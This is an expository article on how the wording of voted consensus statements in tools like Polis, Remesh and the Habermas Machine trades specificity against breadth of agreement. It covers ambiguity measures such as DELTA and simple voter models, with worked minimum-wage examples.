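# Specificity and breadth of agreement in voted consensus statements

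## What a voted consensus statement is and what the dispute is about

A voted consensus statement is a short text that participants in a consultation vote on and the organisers then publish as what the group agrees on. Taiwan's government, United Nations missions and a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have run consultations in which people vote on short statements. Participants or facilitators once wrote all of these texts, but language models now often draft them.

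The same proposal can be put to a vote in very different wordings. A group discussing low pay, for example, might vote on "Wages should be fair" or on "Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour by April 2029". A government that accepted the first would have promised very little, because it could raise the minimum wage, top up low pay through the tax system, strengthen the unions, or do nothing and maintain that wages are already fair. The second wording rules out doing nothing, raising the minimum wage only to £14, or waiting until 2030, and anyone could check in May 2029 whether the government had kept its promise. Ministers would still have to decide whether the rise comes in one step or several and whether apprentices get the full rate.

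Nearly everyone can vote for the first wording. People who run these consultations disagree about how many would vote for a wording like the second, and about what to do if far fewer would.

### How groups produce these statements

In an ordinary election, the options are on the ballot before anyone votes. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) point out that participants in a deliberation generate and refine the options as they go. As a result, they may never compare loose and precise versions of the same proposal.

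**Polis** is an open-source web application, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. An organiser writes a brief prompt and may add a few initial statements. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, one at a time, but cannot reply to each other. Someone who likes a proposal but not its date cannot amend it, and can only vote it down, pass, or write a rival version that others may not see.

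The software records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which votes vary most. People who vote alike appear close together on the map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that separates them most cleanly.

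To find common ground, Polis calculates the share of each group's votes that are "agree" and multiplies these shares together. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the shares are multiplied so that a single small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score down, even if every other group supports it unanimously. None of these steps uses the text of the statements, so a platitude and a costed plan with the same votes get the same score.

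**Remesh** is a platform where a moderator leads a group through a text dialogue. In the basic cycle described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), participants answer an open question in their own words, then say whether they agree with other people's answers and choose the better of two answers. With hundreds or thousands of participants, each person can judge only a small fraction of the answers. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh therefore trains a model on all the votes cast and uses it to infer the missing ones. It combines the cast and inferred votes to report percentage agreement, overall and for each demographic group.

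This step is generally called matrix completion. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) defines it formally. The organiser observes only part of a full table of what every participant thinks of every proposition, and a model predicts the missing entries without changing the observed ones. The paper also examines whether the completed table keeps the collective properties of the real one. If the errors within a group all leaned one way, they would shift that group's approval figure even if most individual predictions were right. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, put the reported accuracy of Remesh's inference at 75 to 80%. An approval figure taken partway through a Remesh dialogue therefore combines observed responses with predicted ones.

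Organisers can still finish by counting actual votes. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe how the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did this. A language model condensed the answers with high estimated agreement on all sides into a handful of statements. Reviewers from each side checked the drafts, and participants then voted on every statement, so no votes had to be inferred.

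Google DeepMind built the **Habermas Machine**, which is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a batch of candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for every member. Both models had extra training on the ratings and rankings of earlier participants. The system then runs a ranked-choice count of the predicted rankings to pick the few drafts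 that the group sees.

The participants then rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system writes new drafts based on the critiques, the group ranks again, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the new one. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes. Participants can use their critiques to ask for more detail, which Polis voters cannot do. But participants may never see a detailed draft if the second model predicts that they will dislike it.

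### Specificity, ambiguity and breadth

A statement's specificity is how many concrete actions or outcomes it rules out. The actions and outcomes it leaves open are its permitted set, which is very large for "Wages should be fair" and much smaller for the £15 wording. A general statement is one with low specificity.

Two statements are easiest to compare when one permits everything the other does. For example, "Raise the minimum wage", "Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour" and "Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour by April 2029" are graded versions of one proposal, meaning that each wording fixes one more detail than the last. "Wages should be fair" does not fit neatly at the start of this series, because someone who thinks that only the market sets fair wages would say that the £15 rule is unfair.

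Ambiguity, by contrast, is the degree to which readers disagree about, or cannot tell, what a statement permits. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, observe that researchers sometimes use "vagueness", "specificity" and "concreteness" for the same idea. They illustrate ambiguity with a school rule, "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The rule neither clearly prohibits nor clearly permits this.

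A general statement need not be ambiguous. "The government may set the minimum wage anywhere between £12 and £20" leaves a great deal open, but readers can tell exactly what it leaves open. "Raise the minimum wage to £15 for regular staff by April 2029" is quite specific, yet employers and unions could argue for years over who counts as regular staff. The difference matters because an organiser can often remove an ambiguity by adding a definition, while leaving the real choices open.

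Breadth of agreement is the share of participants who approve a statement, overall and within each opinion group. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that approves statement *s*, the group minimum is the smallest value of *a*(*s*, *G*) across the groups being compared. A bridging statement is one with a high group minimum across groups that usually disagree.

The overall share and the group minimum can rank statements in opposite orders. The votes below are from an invented consultation with 70 people in one opinion group and 30 in the other.

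| Statement | Group A (70 people) | Group B (30 people) | Overall approval | Group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages should be fair | 56 (80%) | 27 (90%) | 83% | 80% |
| Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour by April 2029 | 63 (90%) | 6 (20%) | 69% | 20% |
| The same rise, with payroll tax relief for firms with fewer than ten staff | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% | 60% |

The plain £15 wording has higher overall approval than the version with tax relief, 69% to 60%, because Group A is large enough to carry a proposal that Group B dislikes. But its group minimum is lower, at 20% against 60%. The multiplied score in Polis, which includes a small correction for statements with few votes, also favours the version with tax relief, at about 0.35 against 0.19. That version is the most specific of the three, so in this made-up case an extra detail lowers overall support but raises support in Group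 B.

The group minimum can favour a statement that most participants do not approve. Revel and Pénigaud give the example of one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and another that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. The second has the higher group minimum, but if the two parties are the same size, about two-thirds of all participants did not approve it. The group minimum also depends on how the organiser or the software defines the groups. Polis derives its groups from the votes themselves, whereas Remesh reports agreement for demographic groups, so the same ballots could yield two different minimums. A published claim of broad agreement is hard to judge without the overall approval rate, the group minimum and an explanation of how the groups were formed.

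### The two positions

Many people who work with these systems expect more detailed statements to get fewer votes. Konya and colleagues, reflecting on the peacebuilding dialogues, write that it is typically easier to find agreement across groups on anodyne or abstract statements than on specific or prescriptive ones. They reason that each added detail gives someone grounds to refuse. If a statement specifies £15, it loses some of the people who had £13 or £18 in mind, and if it also specifies 2029, it loses some of those who think small firms need longer. A system that ranks statements by agreement alone will then tend to put the blandest at the top.

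*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a linguistic anthropologist's critique of Polis, draws a harsher conclusion. Connor argues that experiments in adding language models to Polis risk producing "illusions of consensus", in which a group thinks it agrees but its agreement has no substance anyone could act on. Others who expect detail to lose votes are less worried about vague wording. Dong and colleagues note that open wording can let people who share a broad goal postpone their disagreement over the means. It can also leave room for unforeseen circumstances.

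The opposing view is that the loss comes from how people are asked and how drafts are chosen. On this view, a group asked what it values will answer with values, and a language model told to write something everyone will accept will write something bland. Connor's own account supports this view. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the bland statements in the critique after the developers of Polis asked it for comments likely to get consensus. Claude worked from a summary that already left out the street names and internet companies residents had mentioned, so on this view the detail was lost before anyone could vote against it.

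Adding detail to a proposal may also win it votes. Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous proposal can fail to reassure either side about what it would mean in practice, and that bridging may depend on finding concrete solutions both groups can endorse. For example, an employer might reject "Raise the minimum wage" for fear that it means £20 next year, but accept a rise to £15 in 2029.

Much of the disagreement depends on how voters read open wording. A generous voter would approve a statement if at least one of the actions it permits is acceptable. Each added detail shrinks the set of permitted actions, so it can lose this person's vote but never win it. A more suspicious voter would approve only if every permitted action is acceptable, so added detail can only help, by ruling out actions they might object to. Real voters presumably fall between the two and judge a statement by what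 they expect to follow from it, which depends partly on how much they trust whoever will carry it out. The first position assumes that most voters are closer to the generous one.

The two camps disagree less about selection. Konya and colleagues, who state the pessimistic view, also call for automated measures of concreteness to use alongside the agreement scores. That would make little sense if no statement were both specific and widely supported. The camps still disagree about how many such statements there are, and whether better questions and drafting would produce more.

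An organiser has to act before anyone settles this dispute. With the invented votes above, the choice is between a wording that 83% approve but that binds the government to almost nothing, and one that 60% of each group approve and that a ministry could start to implement. If the organiser chooses the first, whoever interprets the text later makes the real decision. This can have serious consequences. Dong and colleagues cite the 1995 referendum on Quebec's sovereignty, which failed by barely a percentage point on a question that left real doubt about what a Yes would have mandated. Choosing the second wording means publishing, as the view of the group, a statement that two in five of its members did not approve. The organiser must decide which details to fix and how much agreement to give up for them. Someone who judges a statement after its adoption must work out how much of its approval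 is due to what the text leaves open.

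## Measuring how specific a statement is

An evaluator must measure how much a statement leaves open, without using the votes, before working out how much of its approval is due to that openness. If an organiser classifies statements as specific or general by whether they lost or won, the claim that specific statements lose votes becomes true by definition.

First impressions are not much more reliable. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. When asked whether a statute was ambiguous, students gave answers that depended strongly on which policy they preferred. The bias did not appear when the question was whether ordinary readers of English would read the text the same way. An organiser who likes a proposal may similarly find nothing unclear in it.

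Specificity and ambiguity also need separate measures. A single vagueness score might give similar scores to the general but clear wording that allows any minimum wage from £12 to £20 and the specific but ambiguous £15 rise for "regular staff". The drafter would not know whether to make the statement more specific or define a term. A researcher who found that vague statements win votes could not tell whether voters liked the flexibility or misread the text.

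### Counting what a statement rules out

The most direct way to measure a statement's specificity is to list things a government might do and mark which ones the statement rules out. The table below does this for four wordings, in an imaginary country where the minimum wage is £12.50.

| Possible action | "Anywhere between £12 and £20" | "Raise the minimum wage" | "Raise it to £15" | "Raise it to £15 by April 2029" |
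|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the minimum wage at £12.50 | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Keep it at £12.50 and top up low pay through the tax system | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Raise it to £14 in April 2029 and stop there | Permitted | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Raise it to £15 in April 2031 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Ruled out |
| Raise it to £15 in April 2029 for all workers | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
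| Raise it to £15 in April 2029 but keep apprentices on £13 | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Actions ruled out** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The "unclear" cells do not count towards specificity. They show where a wording is ambiguous. For example, almost all the cells for "Wages should be fair" would be "unclear". The organiser should total these cells separately.

The count depends on which actions are on the list. Adding rises to £14.10 and £14.20 would make the £15 wordings look more specific, even though the wordings stayed the same. A fair list contains actions that somebody in the consultation wants or fears, or that officials might take, and the organiser should write it before comparing drafts. Which rows a detail rules out is also important, because excluding "do nothing" usually matters more than excluding a short delay. With graded versions, the order is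 already known, and the list shows how big each step is.

*A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language* (Yeomans, 2021) offers a test of specificity that works on a single text, so it can be used when an adopted statement has no rival drafts to compare it with. Two research assistants rated study plans written by 5,172 online students. They called a plan specific if the student could carry it out without more detail and an observer could objectively check that it had happened. Although the assistants had practised together, their ratings correlated at only 0.64, so a single reader's rating deserves some caution.

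### How DELTA scores ambiguity

Each "unclear" in the table is one person's opinion. Dong and colleagues' method, DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), uses a poll instead.

The organiser first collects cases, which are concrete situations or actions to which the statements might apply. The cases should be realistic and borderline enough for people to argue about. The organiser then recruits raters with varied stakes in the subject. For every case, each rater answers two yes-or-no questions: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this?

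Raters need to be asked separately whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, because they can sensibly answer no to both. For example, one of the university speech policies that Dong and colleagues tested reads "The university affirms its commitment to truth." One of the cases was an instructor's Instagram post about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A rater might well think the policy neither permits nor prohibits the post.

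DELTA combines the two answers into one judgment. If *q* is 1 when the rater says the statement permits the case and 0 otherwise, and *q′* is 1 when the rater says it prohibits the case and 0 otherwise, the judgment is

*x* = (*q* + (1 − *q′*)) / 2.

A rater who says "permitted, not prohibited" gets *x* = 1, and one who says "prohibited, not permitted" gets 0. A rater who gives the same answer to both questions gets 0.5.

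The next step is to average *x* over all the raters, which gives *x̄*, and to calculate the disagreement on the case:

*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*).

Two raters drawn at random give conflicting verdicts with probability 2*x̄*(1 − *x̄*). This probability is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A statement's DELTA score is the mean of *d* over all its cases.

Suppose four raters apply "Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour by April 2029" to three cases.

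| Case | Judgments (*x*) | Average (*x̄*) | Disagreement (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15 in April 2029, with apprentices on £13 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| £15 in April 2029, phased in over two years before that | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| £14 in April 2029 and no further rise | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is (1 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or about 0.58. Apprentices are the largest source of disagreement, and adding a few words to the statement could resolve that disagreement.

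A high score can arise in two ways: individual readers may be unable to tell what the statement implies, or they may each be sure and contradict one another. The formula separates these exactly. With *ℓ* raters, and *s*² as the variance of their judgments,

*d* = (4/*ℓ*) Σ *x*(1 − *x*) + 4*s*².

The sum is the within-rater part of *d*, and only undecided raters contribute to it. The term 4*s*² is the between-rater part. No one in the example was undecided, so all the disagreement there is between raters. If all four raters had been undecided about the £14 case, its *d* would have been 1, all of it within raters, and the statement's score would have risen to 0.92. If two raters are undecided about a case and the other two take opposite sides, *d* is again 1, but half comes from each part.

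Individual uncertainty and disagreement between people call for different remedies. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured the two separately on two tasks: rating how similar pairs of words are and how toxic online comments are. It then chose a remedy for each item, either adding context to reduce uncertainty or having people deliberate to reduce disagreement. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, individual uncertainty fell by 21% on one task and 26% on the other, and disagreement fell by 22% and 11%. In a simulation, giving every item the same remedy lowered one kind of uncertainty on average but raised the other. For a drafter, high individual uncertainty suggests that a definition is missing, while high disagreement may mean that the group has not yet made the decision the text appears to record.

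DELTA does not measure specificity. The wording that allows anything from £12 to £20 would score close to 0, because everyone can see what it permits. A platitude can score close to 1 because it has no bearing on the cases, so raters answer no to both questions. However, the organiser can use the same answers to measure specificity by counting the cases that nearly all raters call prohibited.

### How well simulated raters match people

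Polling real people about every draft takes time, so Dong and colleagues also built a version that uses language models throughout. GPT-5 receives two competing wordings and writes scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. It also invents stakeholders in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and writes a five-sentence description of each. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers both questions as each stakeholder would. The researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning because reasoning tends to make the simulated people agree.

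They compared this version with real readers in one domain, university policies on speech. They wrote 20 policies, ranging from platitudes to a rule modelled on the American legal test for incitement, and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty American adults, ten each of Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. They told the participants to apply the text as a referee would, whatever they thought of the speech or the policy.

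The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The simulated ranking therefore accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in the human ranking. This is enough to identify the most ambiguous statements in a batch of fifty, but not to choose between two careful drafts. Other automatic measures did worse. Language models' direct ratings of each policy's ambiguity correlated only weakly with the human scores. Asking the models to imagine how much people would disagree also worked poorly, even though the prompt described how DELTA works.

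The simulated ranking is stable. Rankings based on only 10 of the 20 cases and 10 of the 30 simulated raters had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking. This shows only that adding more raters and cases of the same kind would change the ranking little. If the model consistently misjudges how farmers, for example, read a rule, simulating more farmers will not correct the error.

Nobody has yet checked the simulated scores against human scores for the kinds of statements that groups vote on. Dong and colleagues used the simulated scores to study whether more ambiguous Polis and Habermas Machine statements win broader support, and found no sign that they do. That result relies on a scoring method whose only human test concerned campus speech in the United States.

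Human raters are not very expensive. Each participant in the speech study judged two policies in about 18 minutes and earned $6. At that rate, getting 30 ratings for each of four drafts would take 60 people and cost an organiser $360, plus the recruitment platform's fees. For a statement that a government may act on, paying human raters is a better use of money than running a larger simulation.

### Wording that only sounds concrete

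Dong and colleagues distinguish surface ambiguity, how vague a text seems when read on its own, from operational ambiguity, how much people disagree when they apply it. One of their examples is a rule that new commercial developments must achieve net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion. It reads like a regulation, but people could disagree about what complies. A developer who buys carbon offsets from a reforestation project abroad would say that the building does, and an environmental campaigner might say it does not. People could also argue about whether the tenants' emissions count, or whether a block of flats above a row of shops is commercial. By contrast, "Nothing should have to burn inside a home to keep it warm" sounds like a slogan, but almost anyone could tell that it rules out a gas boiler and allows a heat pump.

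The researchers built an adversarial test around this difference. They wrote vague-sounding policies that depended on a feature of the cases that two groups of readers would classify the same way, and concrete-sounding policies that depended on a feature the groups would classify differently. The cases covered every combination of the two features, so the groups should agree on each case under the vague-sounding policies and disagree on each case under the concrete-sounding ones. The full test had 20 policies, 32 cases and 30 simulated raters, and took its subject from Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic.

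DELTA ranked the ten policies designed to produce agreement as the ten least ambiguous. The direct ratings, averaged across GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Newer models might give better direct ratings. The test also favours DELTA, because the descriptions of the simulated raters included how each group understands the contested terms. The test shows that polling on cases can reveal a disagreement that direct ratings miss, provided the raters hold the opposing views, but not that simulated raters would discover a split nobody had thought of. According to the paper, someone could design a similar test that DELTA would fail.

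Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide real examples because each contract has a written rule for deciding who has won. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) quotes a rule from the exchange Kalshi under which a contract paid out if a particular Claude model was the top-ranked AI model at 10:00 AM Eastern Time on 30 April 2026. The rule specified the model, the day and the hour, but not which ranking counted. An ordinary word can also make a rule unclear. According to Mondaq's *It's Not on the House*, about $57 million of trading depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone.

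### Word scores and clarity rubrics

The simplest check that needs no cases or raters averages the concreteness scores of a statement's words, taken from a published list. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, compiled the best-known list by asking more than 4,000 people to rate words from 1 to 5. Their instructions defined a concrete word as one for something people can experience through their senses or actions. Concreteness in this sense has little to do with what a policy permits. "Give hungry children hot soup" mentions things people can see and taste, but it doesn't specify an amount or date. "Increase the statutory contribution rate by two percentage points" specifies an exact change in abstract words.

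Concreteness and specificity differ even for single words. Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, point out that people can see and touch both food and bananas, but "food" covers far more. In *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, Bolognesi and Caselli found a correlation of only 0.32 between human ratings of concreteness and specificity. Averaging word scores over a whole statement also ignores word order, so "Raise wages before cutting taxes" and "Cut taxes before raising wages" would get much the same score. Given these problems, it is unsurprising that the dictionary scores had little relationship with human disagreement in the campus speech study.

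The dictionary works better on some kinds of text than others. Yeomans found that its scores correlated at 0.44 with human ratings of how specific the students' plans were. For a simple model trained on rated plans from other courses, the correlation was 0.73. On written advice, the dictionary's correlation was only 0.16 after allowing for length, while length alone correlated at 0.54 with the human ratings. A platform with thousands of statements could have people rate some of them and train a model on those ratings. In Yeomans's simulations, the gains from extra ratings tapered off after about 500.

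A clarity rubric is a checklist of common drafting faults. Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, tested one on a sample of 10,000 prediction-market contracts. GPT-4.1 scored each contract from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity) on each of ten possible faults, and a statistical model used the scores to predict which contracts traders would dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked the disputed one about three times in four. Contracts in the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in dispute as those in the best. The faults that best predicted disputes were a vaguely defined core question, doubt about which entity counts, and no named source for settling the result.

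Hall and Paschal note that the language model may have memorised some of the disputes, and that events which are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. While refining their prompt, they also found that the model graded contracts that fell back on a "census of credible reporting" too leniently until they told it to grade the weakest route to a decision that the contract allowed. An organiser can read a voted statement in a similar way, by asking what the least cooperative official could do while still claiming to comply.

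Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 contracts on the exchange Polymarket, of which traders disputed 0.31%. Their model ranked a disputed contract above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But even among the riskiest 5% of contracts, only about 1.7% ended in dispute, so a bad score is a reason to reread a text and no more than that. Several features went with higher risk when they compared contracts on similar subjects from the same period:

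- Each extra school grade of reading difficulty raised the odds of a dispute by 23%.
- Contracts with no identifiable source for the result had about five times the odds of those settled by an automatic data feed.
- Contracts with any clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement, had 3.8 times the odds of those with none. Among contracts that had such clauses, fuller coverage went with fewer disputes.

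The authors suggest that drafters add these clauses when they foresee trouble. The clause "except for small firms" in a voted statement is a similar warning, so the organiser should check whether everyone agrees on what a small firm is.

They also tried a simple specificity index, which gives one point each for a named source, a date and a number, and subtracts points for vague phrases. Contracts with higher scores attracted more trading, but the index was not among the features that distinguished disputed contracts in every check. It would also have given the Kalshi rule a point for its date, even though the outcome depended on the missing ranking.

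### A procedure for comparing drafts

An organiser with a few days and a modest budget could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write 15 to 20 possible actions before comparing any drafts. Include what each opinion group wants, what each fears, and a few actions that would satisfy the letter of a draft while defeating its purpose.
2. Check each draft against the whole list and count the actions it rules out. Record the unclear ones separately.
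3. Correct obvious faults with a rubric. Who must act, on whom, by how much, by when, and who decides whether they have done it?
4. Ask about 30 people per draft, drawn from every opinion group and from those who would carry out the policy, whether it permits and whether it prohibits each action.
5. Calculate the DELTA scores and look at the cases with the most disagreement. Add a definition where raters were undecided, and take the question back to the group where they were sure but split.
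6. Publish the list of actions and both results alongside the statement, so that others can challenge the choice of cases.

The wording of the questions in step 4 affects the result. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) asked more than 1,500 law students to interpret disputed statutes without regard to the outcome they wanted, in a study titled *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*. One statute gave longer sentences to anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug offence, and the students had to decide whether this covered offering to trade a gun for cocaine. The students found it very hard to keep their preferences out of their readings. Asking how ordinary readers would understand the text reduced the influence of those preferences.

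That version of the question suits an organiser who wants to know whether the wording itself is clear. It may understate later disagreement, though, because employers and unions will read an adopted statement with their own interests in mind. If raters disagree when asked for their own reading but expect ordinary readers to agree, a clearer definition may not end the dispute.

Several signs suggest that a measure is misleading. If the scores rise and fall with the length of the statements, it may be measuring little besides length. If supporters of a proposal find it clear and opponents find it ambiguous, the ratings may partly reflect approval. A ranking that changes when the organiser leaves out half the cases is too unstable to use. A DELTA score is meaningful only for the cases and raters used to produce it, so there is no general threshold below which a statement is clear enough, and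 a 0.3 from one consultation can't be compared with a 0.4 from another.

Anyone using simulated raters also needs to read the raters' descriptions. For a British question about reducing the prison population, Dong and colleagues' system produced a 67-year-old homeowner from Oakland County, Michigan, who wanted the savings to go towards property tax relief. The prompt had not mentioned Britain. The researchers also scored English machine translations of the Taiwanese and Austrian statements, which may have introduced some ambiguity and removed some that was in the originals.

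Drafters who know the test cases in advance can add a phrase to settle each one and leave everything else as unclear as before. The organiser should therefore hold back about a third of the cases until the wording is final.

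## Working out what an added detail costs in support

Whether an added detail must lose votes depends on how voters treat what the wording leaves open. To model this, suppose that each voter *i* would accept a set *A*ᵢ of implementations, and that each statement *s* permits a set *P*(*s*). Adding a detail to *s* only removes implementations from *P*(*s*). Whether that gains or loses votes depends on how each voter decides based on *A*ᵢ and *P*(*s*).

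### Three ways of reading open wording

A generous voter approves *s* if *P*(*s*) and *A*ᵢ overlap, and a suspicious voter only if *P*(*s*) lies wholly inside *A*ᵢ. Adding detail shrinks *P*(*s*), which can end an overlap but never create one, so support among generous voters can only fall or stay the same. As long as the new detail does not contradict the rest of the text, support among suspicious voters can only rise or stay the same, because if *P*(*s*) already lies inside *A*ᵢ, it still does after it shrinks.

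A forecasting voter predicts how a statement will be implemented and approves it if they could accept that implementation. A new detail may change the prediction from an acceptable implementation to an unacceptable one, or the reverse, so support can rise or fall. The claim that added detail can never win votes therefore holds only for generous voters. Among suspicious voters, added detail can never lose votes.

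*The Complexity of Campaigning* (Siler, Miles and Goldsmith, 2017) sets out and extends a similar result by Walter Dean and Rohit Parikh about election candidates. In Dean and Parikh's model, optimistic and pessimistic voters each picture one outcome that a candidate's words permit, while "expected-value" voters average over all of them. A candidate facing optimists does best to say nothing, and one facing pessimists does best to take a position on every issue. In *The Logic of Campaigning*, Parikh (2009) conjectured that candidates who say things like "God bless America" must be assuming that at least some voters are optimists.

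If voters judge an open issue by averaging over the candidate's possible answers, some complete set of positions always gives at least as much total satisfaction as leaving issues open. The voters' total satisfaction with an issue left open is a weighted average of what it would be if the candidate said yes and what it would be if the candidate said no, so at least one of those answers does as well as leaving the issue open. The candidate can give that answer and then do the same for each remaining issue. But a vote on a statement counts approvals, which can fall even when total satisfaction doesn't.

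### One hundred voters and a minimum wage

Suppose 100 people must agree on an hourly minimum wage, in whole pounds, for a country that has none. Thirty of them (the low bloc) would accept anything from £11 to £13, forty (the middle bloc) anything from £12 to £15, and thirty (the high bloc) anything from £14 to £17. The table shows how many people would approve each of four graded versions of the proposal.

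| The minimum wage should be... | If all are generous | If all are suspicious | If all expect the lowest permitted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| between £11 and £17 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| between £12 and £15 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| either £13 or £14 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| £14 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The widest wording gets all 100 votes if people read it generously and none if they read it suspiciously, although their preferences are the same in each column. The columns match in the last row because a statement that permits only one figure leaves no room for either reading. £12, £13, £14 and £15 each get 70 votes, the most of any figure, and the other three get 30 each.

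Support among generous voters also falls very unevenly as detail is added. Narrowing the range from seven amounts to two loses no votes, and all 30 lost votes come from the final choice between £13 and £14. An organiser who tested only the first and last wordings might conclude that this group dislikes specific proposals, when only that final choice divides it.

Real groups will contain both generous and suspicious people. If a share *g* of every bloc is generous, the widest wording gets 100*g* votes and "either £13 or £14" gets 40 + 60*g*. The narrower wording therefore gets more votes unless everyone is generous, when the two tie. £14 alone beats the widest wording when fewer than 70% are generous, and beats "either £13 or £14" when fewer than half are.

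Adding detail can also lose votes because of what voters expect. Suppose again that everyone expects the lowest permitted figure. "Between £13 and £17" then gets 70 votes because people expect £13, but "£16" gets only 30.

None of the single figures is a bridging statement. Nobody in the low bloc accepts £14, and nobody in the high bloc accepts £13. If the blocs are also the opinion groups, the group minimum is zero at every figure from £11 to £17. Choosing £14 loses 30 votes out of 100, all of them from the low bloc.

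### Adding up clauses

Most statements contain several details, and an organiser may have polled each one separately. Suppose three details each get 80% approval, and people reject the whole statement if they reject any of them. If opinions on the three details are unrelated, approval of the whole statement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Opinions on the parts of one proposal are rarely unrelated. If the same 20 people in every 100 object to all three clauses, the whole statement keeps 80%. If a different 20 object to each, then 60 people object to something and only 40% approve. In general, for *k* clauses with approval shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the share who accept all of them lies between

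max(0, *p*₁ + ... + *p*ₖ − (*k* − 1))

and the smallest of the shares. Ten clauses that each get 95% could together get anything from 50% to 95%, and would get about 60% if opinions were unrelated.

A statement with several contested clauses gets the most overall approval when the same people object to all of them, but this may be the worst case for agreement across groups. If 20 of 100 voters object to every clause and make up one opinion group, the statement gets 80% approval overall and none from that group. The organiser can't detect this from separate polls on each clause, and needs either to see each person's answers to all the clauses together or to hold a vote on the full text.

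The arithmetic also assumes that people vote against a statement if they object to any one clause. Some people will instead weigh the clauses against each other. In the case where a different 20 people object to each clause, each of the 60 objectors likes two clauses and dislikes one. If they care about all three equally, they may well approve the statement, which would then get 100% instead of 40% with the same three poll results.

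### A clause that wins votes back

In Siler and colleagues' paper, each voter has a weight between −1 and 1 for every issue, positive if they want the measure and negative if they oppose it. A voter's satisfaction with an outcome is the sum of the weights for the measures it includes, minus the sum of the weights for those it leaves out.

A small shop owner might oppose a £14 minimum wage (weight −0.4) but badly want payroll tax relief for small firms (weight 0.6). A £14 wage with the relief is worth −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 to her, and a £14 wage without it is worth −0.4 − 0.6 = −1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the bare statement "£14" is worth −0.4, and she votes against it. Adding a clause that promises the relief raises the value to 0.2, and she votes for it. A shop worker with weights of 0.7 for the wage and −0.2 for the relief approves either version. The clause gains the owner's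 vote without losing the worker's because they care most about different things.

Suppose now that the whole low bloc would accept £14 if it came with the relief, and that five people in the middle bloc and five in the high bloc would reject any package containing it. The amended statement gets 90 votes however people read it, assuming that nothing else of importance is open. What it gains over the bare "£14" depends on how they read that wording, now that the tax question is in play:

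- Generous voters all approve the bare wording, since each can imagine the version they like. The clause costs ten votes.
- If voters are suspicious, the low bloc rejects the bare wording because the relief might not come, and the ten opponents reject it because it might. The clause raises support from 60 to 90.
- If everyone forecasts that there will be no relief, the clause raises support from 70 to 90.

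The group minimum rises even more. For forecasting voters, it goes from zero to 83%. The low bloc had the minimum before, and the high bloc has it now, with 25 of 30 approving.

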